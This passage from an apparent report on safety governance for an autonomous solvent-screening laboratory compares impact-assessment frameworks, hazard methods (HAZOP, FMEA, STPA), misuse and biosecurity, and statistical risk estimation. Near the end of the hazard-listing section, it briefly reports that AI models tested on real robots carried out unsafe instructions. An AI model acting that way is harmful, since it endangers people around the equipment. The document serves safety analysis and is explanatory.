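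The most useful part for an autonomous laboratory is a list of changes that should prompt the organisation to consider a new assessment. These include new uses or users, different data, a change in the system's type, complexity or performance, a different operating environment, and new laws or interested parties. The organisation should do the new assessment before it makes the change.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is also voluntary and focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. Assessors judge each possible harm by its severity, the number and vulnerability of the people it would affect, whether it is reversible, and how likely it is. They repeat the review as the system or its surroundings change.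 An organisation may reorder the parts or use only some of them, so a laboratory could claim to follow HUDERIA without engaging stakeholders.

HUDERIA's first part includes the question of whether AI is an appropriate solution at all, which laboratories can easily skip. In the example laboratory, the university would have to explain why a chemist with a fixed daytime plan could not do the screening.

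Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete its assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers determine the system's impact level. Under the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must publish the results before the system goes into production, meet the requirements for that level, and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. According to the Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the directive covers decisions about public services such as employment insurance and passports. It would therefore not apply to a government laboratory's solvent planner.

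### Compliance with impact assessments and their effects

Canada's directive took effect in April 2019, and departments were slow to comply. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, a trade-press article, cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The defence department had failed to do one. The Treasury Board replied that departments were responsible for publishing their own results and that more would follow. These early figures do not describe compliance today.

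A New York City law produced a similar pattern. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a bias audit, which is narrower than an impact assessment, and to publish a summary. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers can largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. A laboratory that decides for itself which changes are "significant" would create the same problem for anyone checking on it.

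There is some evidence that published assessments help people outside government. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Canadian immigration lawyer who reads them to learn how the immigration agency's systems affect his clients, including decisions about whether they may work. The World Privacy Forum (2024) found that the Canadian team repeatedly revised the tool's criteria, requirements and scoring, and regarded it as a work in progress. Neither finding shows that an assessment prevented a harmful decision. To show that, researchers would have to compare error rates, complaints or successful appeals for similar systems with and without an assessment.

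### Equity checks in agile development

Software teams often use agile development, building a product in short rounds and revising their plans after each one. In Scrum, the most common version, a round lasts a month or less and ends with a review of what the team has produced. *Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka, 2024) proposes adapting Scrum so that teams look for unfair treatment and violations of people's rights throughout the work. Teams would try to find such problems early and keep watching for unforeseen incidents afterwards.

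An earlier experiment by Hundt and other colleagues, *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), shows why a robotics team might need these checks. The researchers gave a simulated robot blocks with photographs of faces on them and told it to put "the criminal" in a box. A face can't show that someone is a criminal, so the robot should have left the blocks alone, but it picked Black men more often than White men. The robot relied on a general image-text matching model that others had trained, and a laboratory that builds its planner on an outside model can import faults in the same way.

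In the example laboratory, the developers could use an equity check to examine who a software change would burden. A new schedule might move the noisiest runs to the early morning or leave the lowest-paid technician to clear up more breakages. The developers could correct either problem in the next round. But the 2024 work is a proposal and offers no evidence that teams using it cause less harm. Standard Scrum also gives the power to cancel a round to the product owner, who sets the team's priorities and may be under pressure to deliver.

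### Physical hazards and rapid change

| Framework | Who runs it | When it repeats | Who takes part | What it produces | Can it stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible innovation, as in the Human Brain Project | An ethics team within the project | Meetings every two months, reports every year | Researchers, outside experts and some citizens | Opinions, recommendations and short reports | No direct power; it advises the project's leaders |
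| Stanford review | A university panel, with the funder | Before funding, with yearly updates planned | Applicants and academics from several fields | Agreed mitigations and a recommendation | It can delay a grant and advise against it |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The organisation that builds or uses the AI | On the organisation's schedule and before major changes | Staff and other interested parties | A documented assessment | Only if the organisation's approval process allows it |
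| HUDERIA | Any public or private body | When the system or its setting changes | A mixed team, with stakeholders where appropriate | Risk ratings and a mitigation plan | No power of its own |
| Canada's assessment | The department using the system | On a schedule and when functions or scope change | Mainly officials | A published impact level, with matching requirements | A system may not start until the results are out |
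| Agile development with equity checks | The development team | Every few weeks | Developers, users and relevant experts | Changes to the product and the work plan | The product owner can cancel a round |

All six frameworks handle physical danger poorly. Some of the first applicants to the Stanford review wrote about how to stop an assistive robot from injuring people in laboratory studies, and the organisers regarded that as a matter for the ordinary ethics committee. But that committee protects research participants. A technician refilling bottles or a neighbour is not a participant, so both bodies might overlook the risk of a fire that could hurt them.

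The AI impact assessments have a different weakness. Assessors start with the AI system and treat its surroundings as context, but the danger in the example laboratory comes from the planner, the solvents, the arm's motor and the extraction fan together. An assessor could fill in every section of such a form without working out how much vapour a cracked bottle would release overnight. Calculating that requires engineering hazard methods, which the laboratory has to add whichever framework it chooses.

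When a system changes rapidly, reassessment can be too rare or too frequent. If the example laboratory copied the Human Brain Project's timetable, it would make about 8,300 runs between meetings. If it followed ISO/IEC's list literally, it would reassess after every run, because each result gives the planner new data and may alter its performance. Tying reassessment to the operating envelope avoids both problems, because the planner can then learn freely within those limits. The laboratory should also reassess whenever the planner itself changes, even if the change is a new version of an outside language model that the laboratory did not request.

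Agile teams can easily keep up with software changes. Their habit of releasing early and correcting later is fine for a results screen, where a mistake wastes an afternoon, but dangerous for a rule that switches off a heater at night.

### A choice for the example laboratory

The example laboratory should base its procedure on the Stanford review, because reviewers can influence funding before the university buys equipment or commits to a room. The other frameworks mostly depend on the goodwill of people who want the project to go ahead. Three changes would make the Stanford review suit a machine that will run for years.

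The funder should release the grant in stages. Under the Stanford process, the panel loses most of its leverage once the grant is paid, which here would be before the arm has handled any solvents. The first payment could cover simulation and tests with water, the second daytime work with solvents, and the third unattended running. Each later payment would depend on passing the matching stage gate. The university should agree at the start that the laboratory can continue daytime work if it fails the gate for unattended running.

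The panel should also include a fire-safety engineer, a technician and somebody from outside the university, and should consider injuries to staff and neighbours as well as effects on society. How residents take part is a separate decision. The panel should have written authority to suspend unattended operation after the grant has been paid, since threatening to withhold the next grant would do little about an immediate danger.

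Finally, the laboratory should adapt ISO/IEC's list into reassessment triggers, events that reopen the assessment between planned gates. The panel would review any new solvent, new planner, increase in unattended hours or new group of remote users before the change took effect. The university should write these triggers down in advance, so that the laboratory cannot decide afterwards that a change was too small to count.

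Some parts of the other frameworks are easy enough to add. Once a year, the team could hold a confidential workshop like those in the Human Brain Project, using a scenario such as a remote user asking the planner for the blend that ignites most easily. It could publish its assessment before the first run, as Canadian departments must, leaving out details that would help someone misuse the system. The developers could check the planner's software every two weeks, or about every 1,900 runs, provided they are allowed to tighten the operating envelope in these rounds but not to widen it.

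This combination is untested, and a small laboratory may find it burdensome. The university could reduce the work by having one panel serve several laboratories and review only the night-time envelope, leaving daytime screening to the existing safety committee.

For the language model that tries to change strangers' minds online, the main dangers are deception, manipulation and loss of privacy. HUDERIA would be a better starting point for that experiment, together with an ethics committee that has the power to stop the study.

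## Identifying the possible harms

Three established engineering methods for finding physical dangers would suit the example laboratory. Each requires a different document: a diagram of solvent flow, a list of parts, or a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom. The team using these methods should include a chemist, the technician who refills the bottles, the person who maintains the planner and a fire-safety engineer, since each will know of faults the others have never met. The methods are poor at finding misuse, bad science or lost jobs, so the team has to look for those separately.

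### HAZOP: following the solvent

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, came out of the chemical company ICI. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) dates it to the early 1970s and explains the central idea: a mixed team combines an item, a parameter and a guide word, such as a valve, flow and "too much". The usual guide words include "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For every combination that makes sense, the team works out what could cause it and what would follow. Here are five entries for the example laboratory:

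| Step | Guide word and parameter | What happens | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispense solvent | More volume | A vial meant for 5 ml receives 50 ml | A misplaced decimal point | Solvent overflows onto the bench |
| Dispense solvent | Other than the named solvent | Acetone goes in instead of ethanol | Someone swapped two bottles when refilling | A more volatile blend and a false result |
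| Warm the blend | More temperature | The blend passes 40 °C | The thermometer has slipped out of its holder | Faster evaporation |
| Drain to waste | Reverse flow | Used solvent siphons back into a fresh bottle | A shared tube, and a waste bottle on a higher shelf | Contaminated stock and days of wrong results |
| Extract air | No flow | Vapour collects around the bench | A blocked filter | Fire, if the vapour meets a spark |

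The team should quantify the consequences where it can. If the 500 ml on the bench were all acetone and evaporated at 25 °C, it would produce about 170 litres of vapour. Acetone vapour can burn once it makes up about 2.5% of the air, so this could make nearly 7 cubic metres of air flammable. The 5 ml from a single run could make about 70 litres of air flammable, roughly the volume of a suitcase.

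The siphon is the entry that the other two methods are most likely to miss, because it can start without a broken part or a software command. The team finds it because the word "reverse" makes them look at the tube and imagine the liquid flowing backward.

The quality of a HAZOP analysis depends on its guide words, a point that *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) treats as critical. The standard guide words suit liquids in pipes. The 2018 vehicle study found no standard guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle, and the same problem arises with a planner. The example laboratory could add "repeated" for a command sent twice and "out of date" for a choice based on an old reading.

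### Failure mode and effects analysis: going through the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis, the team lists how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. It usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where 10 means nobody would notice in time. It then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first.

| Part | How it fails | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
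|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent bottle | Cracks | Fire that could kill a technician | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Gripper pads | Wear smooth | The arm drops empty vials and loses runs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Vapour sensor | Silicone fumes deaden it | Power stays on during a leak, and someone could die | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |

This method is good at finding faults like the one in the vapour sensor. Many flammable gas sensors burn a trace of the gas on a hot catalyst, and fumes from an ordinary silicone sealant can coat the catalyst and stop it working. The sensor then reads zero, as it would in clean air. A HAZOP team following the solvent would probably count the sensor as a safeguard without examining it further.

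The products are misleading, though. A cracked bottle that could kill someone scores 40 and worn gripper pads score 64, so a team working down the list would replace the pads first. Multiplying the ratings treats them as amounts, when they are only rankings. Severity ratings of 10 and 4 would then wrongly imply that a death is two and a half times as bad as some lost runs.

Giving severity the most weight is a better way to sort the list than multiplying the scores. *To robotize chemistry laboratories*, by Christophe, includes an early failure table for a robotic synthesis laboratory that writes the scores for severity (which it calls gravity) and probability side by side, so severity always comes first. A reactor knocked over by the robot gets 4 for severity and 1 for probability, which makes 41, while a failed data connection gets 1 and 3, which makes 13. In 2019 the American and German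 car industries replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight. The example laboratory should deal with every failure that could kill before the rest. The occurrence scores are rough guesses at this stage, and the team can replace them with probability estimates later.

Another weakness is that the team normally considers one failure at a time. The cracked bottle gets a 2 for detection because the vapour sensor should catch the leak, but the score should be 9 if silicone has already made the sensor less sensitive.

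### STPA: examining the commands

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. Its handbook, quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), attributes some accidents to "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed". The analysis has four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injury, a fire in the flats or a false published result, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as flammable vapour near a hot motor.
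2. **Draw the control structure.** In the example laboratory, the university sets the operating envelope, staff start the campaign, the planner picks a blend, software checks the choice and the equipment carries it out. Readings travel back the other way.
3. **Find the unsafe commands.** The team goes through every command and looks for contexts in which it would create a hazard.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** The causes might include a wrong reading, a software bug or a misunderstanding between two people.

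A command can be unsafe in four ways, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Take the command to cut the power to the bench, which the example laboratory's software sends when the sensor detects vapour:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Vapour spreads while the arm's motor keeps running |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The cut also stops the extraction fan, in the middle of a spill |
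| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The power goes off after the vapour has reached the motor |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The power returns when the reading drops, while solvent is still evaporating |

The team writes each finding as a sentence that gives the source, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard, following the format in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). An example is "The safety software cuts the bench power while a spill is evaporating, so flammable vapour builds up." The team can see from this sentence that the fan should have its own power supply and be a model that cannot ignite vapour.

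### Safe components in unsafe combinations

In the fan example, every component does its job. The sensor detects the vapour, the switch cuts the power, and the fan stops. Failure mode and effects analysis would pass all three. A HAZOP team might list a power cut as a cause of "no flow", but could easily overlook that the laboratory's own switch cuts the power just when the fan is most needed.

Software can combine badly in the same way. When Bai and colleagues built their self-building laboratory, some devices failed without returning an error, and the AI agent could not tell success from failure. In the example laboratory, a step could instead succeed without being confirmed. The pump might deliver 5 ml, but its confirmation might get lost. The control software, which is reasonably designed to retry any unconfirmed command, would then send the command again, leaving 10 ml in the vial.

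*Safe-SDL* describes how such problems can spread. An error in the AI's reasoning can cause a physical accident. A faulty sensor can give the AI false information about the room, which may lead it to choose a dangerous action even when its reasoning is sound.

New equipment also creates new combinations. Suppose the university buys a battery-powered robot to fetch bottles. The robot and the solvent bench may each have passed a safety review, but someone still has to review them together. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chemist Eye* that lithium batteries could make a fire near a mobile robot more severe. *PREVENT* adds that these batteries can overheat uncontrollably and explode if a fire reaches them.

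STPA can also include the people in charge. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) lists human error, organisational causes and conflicts between controllers among the problems STPA helps analysts find. In the example laboratory, the person on call might restart the bench from home after a string of false alarms. The head of the laboratory and the safety officer might both approve a change because each assumes the other has checked it.

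The drawback of STPA is the effort it takes. An analyst with twenty commands to check must answer 80 questions before starting on causes, and practitioners widely find the method hard to do, according to the 2023 study of language models. A small laboratory could run HAZOP on the whole process, use failure mode and effects analysis on its safety equipment, and keep STPA for the commands that can start a fire or switch off a safeguard.

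### Misuse and the AutoDNA debate

Engineers usually use all three methods to look for unintended events. But in misuse, the equipment works properly and someone gets the harmful result they wanted.

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in 2026, has made this distinction a practical concern. Its AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the instruments that run them. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and recovered it by sequencing. A simulation checks the code the agents write for the instruments before an experiment runs.

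That check makes the laboratory safer to operate. For example, it could catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. But it doesn't establish whether anyone should be doing the experiment. "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity," James Zou wrote in a commentary published with the paper. Turner (2026) agrees in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* and argues that screening for biological misuse needs a separate assessment of the proposed work.

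It is uncertain how much AutoDNA adds to the danger. Turner is concerned that automated laboratories, by reducing the practical skill their users need, lower the barriers to risky work as well as useful research. But he points out that people built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its reagents, restocked it, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no work on cells or animals. The paper did not measure how much the system would help a novice, so it can't settle the question.

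The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that people who set up such an operation are then no longer involved and cannot keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan that includes explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments. Both are concerned with human oversight. An operating envelope already limits the types of experiment a laboratory can run, but for biosecurity a human reviewer should also authorise the purpose of each campaign.

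Turner also recommends access controls, records of who authorised the work, and tests of the complete system. These tests should use agents that can take actions as well as write text, and should show whether the screening recognises prohibited experiments before they run. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues see a wider gap in existing policy, which does not address the combination of capable AI models and remotely accessible laboratories.

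The solvent laboratory is a much milder case, but it also needs an entry for misuse. A remote user could search for the most flammable blend instead of the safest one while keeping every run within the operating envelope. The limits on volume and temperature would protect the room but wouldn't restrict what the user learned. For each campaign, the team should therefore ask who might want the results, as well as what could go wrong during the runs.

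### Errors in the scientific record

A laboratory can publish false results even when it runs without accidents. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, combines robots with an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that in 2023 the lab's team reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Other researchers questioned the results. Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?* quotes a critical preprint from January 2024, which found "systematic errors all the way through" and traced them to both the computational and the experimental work.

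In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues re-examined the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes that the system had reported. They removed the other four from the total because they were inconclusive. They also removed a compound from the discussion because the training data had included it by mistake, and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

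The peer-reviewed re-analysis suggests that the machine identified most of its products correctly. The claim of novelty did more damage, and catching it required someone to search the literature and ask what "new" meant, because no sensor or second measurement would have revealed the problem. A laboratory that makes discoveries quickly needs people with enough time for this work, which Ferreira da Silva and colleagues think are in short supply. They argue that autonomous systems now produce candidate discoveries faster than anyone can verify them, and note that invented citations have appeared even in papers accepted at leading venues.

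*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination, sample mix-ups and ambiguous instructions as persistent problems in biology. A closed loop makes such errors worse because the planner learns from them. If 1% of the example laboratory's results were wrong, it would produce 500 wrong results a year, and each could steer the planner towards the wrong blends. The HAZOP table already includes two causes of wrong results, a swapped bottle and a siphon. The team will find more if it names a false published result as a loss at the start of STPA.

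### Waste, jobs and who benefits

A harm-modelling template from Microsoft can help the team identify harms to society and the environment, which a piping diagram doesn't show. It includes economic loss, environmental impact, loss of privacy and social detriment, and has columns for severity, scale, probability and frequency. It has no entry for harm to the scientific record, so a laboratory would have to add one.

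Waste is the easiest of these to calculate. At 5 ml a run, the example laboratory uses 250 litres of solvent a year, along with 50,000 vials unless someone washes and reuses them. The extraction fan runs day and night and vents vapour outdoors, near the flats. Real systems work on a similar scale. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months.

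However, *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs* (2025) says that these laboratories can reduce the use of materials by choosing experiments better. Both can be true. If a chemist working by hand made 4,000 runs a year with 20 ml of solvent each, or 80 litres in total, the machine would use a quarter as much solvent per run but three times as much overall. Whether that is wasteful depends on how many of the extra runs produce useful results, so the laboratory should record solvent used per useful result as well as per run.

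The evidence on jobs is thinner and consists mostly of opinion. Timothy Noël, a chemist at the University of Amsterdam, makes the optimistic case in HIMS's *embracing automation is not about replacing chemists but about augmenting their capabilities* (2025). He develops such systems and worked on the self-building laboratory, so he knows the field well but also has a stake in it. The trade magazine GEN reports that the line between senior and junior scientists blurs when machines do much of the hands-on work. That could free junior researchers for more interesting tasks or deprive them of the practice that teaches them to spot a bad result. In the example laboratory, the team should ask what the doctoral students will no longer learn and who will respond to alarms at night.

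The benefits may also be shared unevenly. *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery* cites proposals for shared laboratories and public computing credits to stop a few rich institutions from holding most of the capacity. The example laboratory could offer some of its 50,000 runs to researchers elsewhere, but adding remote users would create more chances for misuse. The laboratory's neighbours bear part of the fire risk and get no runs. They may also know of harms the team hasn't considered, which is one reason to consult them before the list is final.

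### Whether an AI may draft the list

Five process steps, six parameters and seven guide words give 210 combinations, which are tedious to go through by hand but take a language model only minutes. Researchers have tried language models on this kind of work since at least 2023, when *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* used ChatGPT for STPA. In the self-building laboratory, AI agents propose hazardous situations, test them in simulation and draft safety guidelines from the results.

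Test results give reason for caution about using models to identify hazards. LabSafety Bench, which *Safe-SDL* cites as evidence that models make serious safety errors, has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios in which a model must name the hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action without answer choices. None of the models that its developers tested scored above 70% on naming the hazards.

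*LABSHIELD* (2026), a newer test from March, also examines whether models can see laboratory hazards, which are often hard to spot in images, such as transparent glassware. Across 32 models, scores fell by an average of 32.0% between multiple-choice questions and more open safety tasks set in professional laboratories. Good multiple-choice scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model would inspect a real laboratory bench. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a 2025 study, in which models' ability to answer questions did not reliably carry over to laboratory work.

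Neither test covered GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models released since, which would probably do better. But a model that recognises a hazard may still fail to act on it. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models carried out unsafe instructions. They also warn that chemical hazards need to be checked during the physical run as well as in simulation.

An AI may therefore draft the hazard list, provided that people remain responsible for it. In the robot studies that used HAZOP-UML, a trained analyst wrote the first version, a colleague revised it, and experts in robotics and in the application then discussed and validated it. This is a sensible division of labour, and an AI could take the analyst's place. The example laboratory's team should write its own short list before reading the draft, because people who start from someone else's list tend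 to overlook what it leaves out. The drafting model should also be different from the planner's model, because a single model could miss the same danger both when listing hazards and when choosing a run.

Then the team should take the merged list into the room and check it against the equipment. The AI will have worked from the diagrams, which may not show, for example, that someone has put the waste bottle on the higher shelf.

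## Estimating the risk and choosing mitigations

Once the team has listed the hazards, it has to decide which to address first and how. Small spills happen often enough that the team can get a usable estimate of their frequency from the laboratory's own log. Serious fires should be too rare to appear in the log, so the team has to estimate their frequency from the failure rates of individual safeguards.

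### What a clean record can prove

The example laboratory finishes its first 1,000 runs in a little over a week. Even if none of them causes a spill, the true spill rate could be well above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

Let *p* be the probability of a spill in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of no spills in *n* runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no spills in *n* runs.

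- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

For the example laboratory, 3/1,000 is 0.003 spills a run, or 150 a year at 50,000 runs. This is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, not a forecast. The same formula gives the earlier figure of 150,000 clean runs for a bound of one spill a year.

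This kind of testing is impractical for a serious fire. To show that such fires happen less than once in 10,000 years, the university would have to run the laboratory for 30,000 years without one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics and software, describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate through statistical testing.

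The laboratory therefore has to limit rare, severe harms by design. If the bench holds at most 500 ml of solvent, a spill there cannot release more than about 170 litres of acetone vapour. Staff can check the solvent limit by looking at the bench, and it protects the neighbours starting with the first run.

### Updating the estimate

The rule of three doesn't account for what the team already knew before it started. Bayesian updating combines that knowledge with the new results. The team assumes that spills follow a Poisson process, in which they occur independently at a steady average rate of λ per run. It then describes its uncertainty about λ with a gamma distribution, whose parameters *a* and *b* act like the number of spills already seen and the number of runs it took to see them. The mean of this distribution, *a*/*b*, is the team's average estimate of the rate.

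The gamma distribution is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The probability of seeing *k* spills in *n* runs is proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ). Multiplying them gives λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+n)λ), which is another gamma distribution, so the team only has to add the number of new spills to *a* and the number of new runs to *b*.

Suppose a similar laboratory has had two spills in 10,000 runs, and the team takes that as its starting point.

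| Evidence | *a* | *b* | Average estimate, spills a year | 95% upper bound, spills a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other laboratory's record | 2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| The same, plus 1,000 clean runs | 2 | 11,000 | 9.1 | 22 |
| The same, plus a full year with three spills | 5 | 60,000 | 4.2 | 7.6 |

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 22 spills a year instead of the 150 from the rule of three. Almost all of that reduction comes from the other laboratory's record, so the team has to justify using it. If the team trusted that record only a tenth as much (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 1,000), the same clean week would cut the average estimate from 10 spills a year to 5. After the full year, the choice of starting point matters less, because the two averages are 4.2 and 3.1.

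Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much these estimates depend on starting assumptions when no harm has been observed yet. For example, suppose doctors give a new contrast agent to 167 patients and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the analysis instead starts from the belief that the new agent is probably about as safe as the old one, the bound is only 0.11%. Starting assumptions that statisticians consider neutral also give different estimates from one another.

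They also warn against using the most pessimistic figure everywhere. In one screening programme, a newborn was the first to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% with the average estimate, which used medical experts' advice. Similarly, if the example laboratory assumed the highest plausible rate of false vapour alarms, the person on call would be too ready to dismiss a real one.

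By the gamma calculation, after 1,000 clean runs the team can be 98.8% confident of a spill-free night of 68 runs, but only 3% confident of a spill-free year. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how aviation handles a similar problem. Flight tests before certification might cover about 1,000 flights, while a successful type of aircraft makes tens of millions. The tests only have to support the first six months with a small fleet, and that experience then supports the next six months with a larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports a formal version of this approach for self-driving vehicles. The example laboratory could extend its night running in the same way, a week and then a month at a time. But the first failure could be the severe one, so the design limits have to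 be in place before the first night.

### When old runs stop counting

All these calculations assume that the next run resembles the earlier ones. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, observes that an assessor can't be certain such assumptions hold, and offers a more cautious method for those who doubt them. An assessor has good reason to doubt them when the planner learns. If it spends a month on blends at 25 °C and then moves to 40 °C, the earlier runs provide little evidence about runs at the higher temperature.

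If a change could affect how often an event happens, the team should stop using runs from before the change to estimate that event's frequency. The team has to decide this separately for each hazard, because a single change rarely affects all of them.

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| New planner | Spill and overheating rates, since it may choose fuller vials or hotter blends | Failure rates of the fan and power supply |
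| New solvent | Vapour levels, fire risk and wear on seals | The arm's record of dropping vials, if the vials and volumes stay the same |
| New gripper | The record of dropped vials | Chemical behaviour of the blends |
| Longer unattended hours | The time it takes someone to notice a leak | Equipment faults that don't depend on who is present |

Expired evidence can still help the team choose a starting point. Engineers have long used the record of an old machine to assess its replacement, but Littlewood, Salako and colleagues caution in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this is harder with software. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that moves to conditions that are probably no harder than before. After 200 failure-free tests in the new conditions, confidence in its safety is 0.844 without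 any earlier evidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free tests from the old conditions raises it only to about 0.899, and more of them add almost nothing.

The example laboratory could give old runs a tenth of their weight after replacing its planner. The five spills in 60,000 runs would then count as half a spill in 6,000, which leaves the average at 4.2 a year. If the new planner causes two spills in its first 5,000 runs, the estimate rises to 11.4 spills a year. With the old runs at full weight, it would rise to only 5.4, and the team might miss the problem. A tenth is a judgement, so the team should choose the weight before it sees the new results. For a severe fire, it should give the old runs no weight and check the safeguards again.

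### Multiplying layers of protection

Layers of protection analysis estimates the frequency of a rare accident from failures that are common enough to measure. The team multiplies the yearly frequency of an initiating event by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed.

Suppose a solvent bottle breaks on the bench at night about once in ten years. The first layer is the control software, which turns the extraction fan up to full speed when it detects vapour, and this fails one time in ten. The second is a switch that cuts the power to everything that could make a spark, and this fails one time in a hundred. If the vapour always ignites when both layers fail, the frequency of fires is:

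0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is one fire in 10,000 years. But the multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail independently. Suppose they share a vapour sensor, and silicone fumes sometimes deaden it. If the dead sensor is to blame on half the occasions when the fan fails to respond, the switch will fail on those occasions too:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 a year

The laboratory should now expect a fire every 200 years, fifty times as often, although it has the same fan and switch. Giving the switch its own sensor would restore much of the protection, though perhaps not all of it, because Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, consider it unrealistic to assume that even differently designed backup systems fail independently. *Safe-SDL* has a similar weakness. It describes its levels of checking as independent, but it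 uses sensor data both to update its simulation and to control the equipment, so one false reading could defeat both.

British safety regulators found many such mistakes after an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour ignited. The mistakes were in analyses that operators of similar sites had to submit for their own tanks. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, describe one analysis in which two workers checked the same tank level. The site assumed that each would make a mistake once in 1,000 checks, multiplied the two figures and claimed an error rate of one in a million. But colleagues at the same site influence each other, so a second check may add very little. The regulators' specialists considered even one error in 1,000 very optimistic without strong evidence. At another company, an engineer's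 only justification for the error rates was that the company had always used them.

A layer also has to be complete. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, requires it to detect the danger, decide what to do and act. An alarm on a phone is only part of a layer, because someone still has to wake up and stop the leak. Chambers also notes that the ordinary control system can be credited with less than a tenfold reduction in risk, so the one-in-ten failure rate for the fan control is at the limit of what the laboratory could claim.

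The failure rate of a safeguard also depends on how often staff test it. If a sensor fails without warning once in ten years and staff test it annually, a failure will go unnoticed for six months on average. The probability that the sensor is dead when needed is then:

0.1 failures a year × 0.5 years = 0.05

That is too high for a layer that should fail no more than one time in a hundred. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.004, which leaves some room for failures of the switch itself.

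The bottle is only one possible cause of a fire, so the team has to repeat the calculation for the other causes and add up the results. The team should use average estimates and show the plausible range beside them. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that multiplying several rule-of-three bounds exaggerates the risk by more than the 95% label implies.

### A penalty in the planner or a limit outside it

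Developers can make a planner avoid danger by subtracting a penalty for risk from the score of each possible experiment. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, sets out a general score of this kind, which combines better prediction, explanation and novelty with cost and risk. A simpler version is:

score = expected information − weight × probability of an accident

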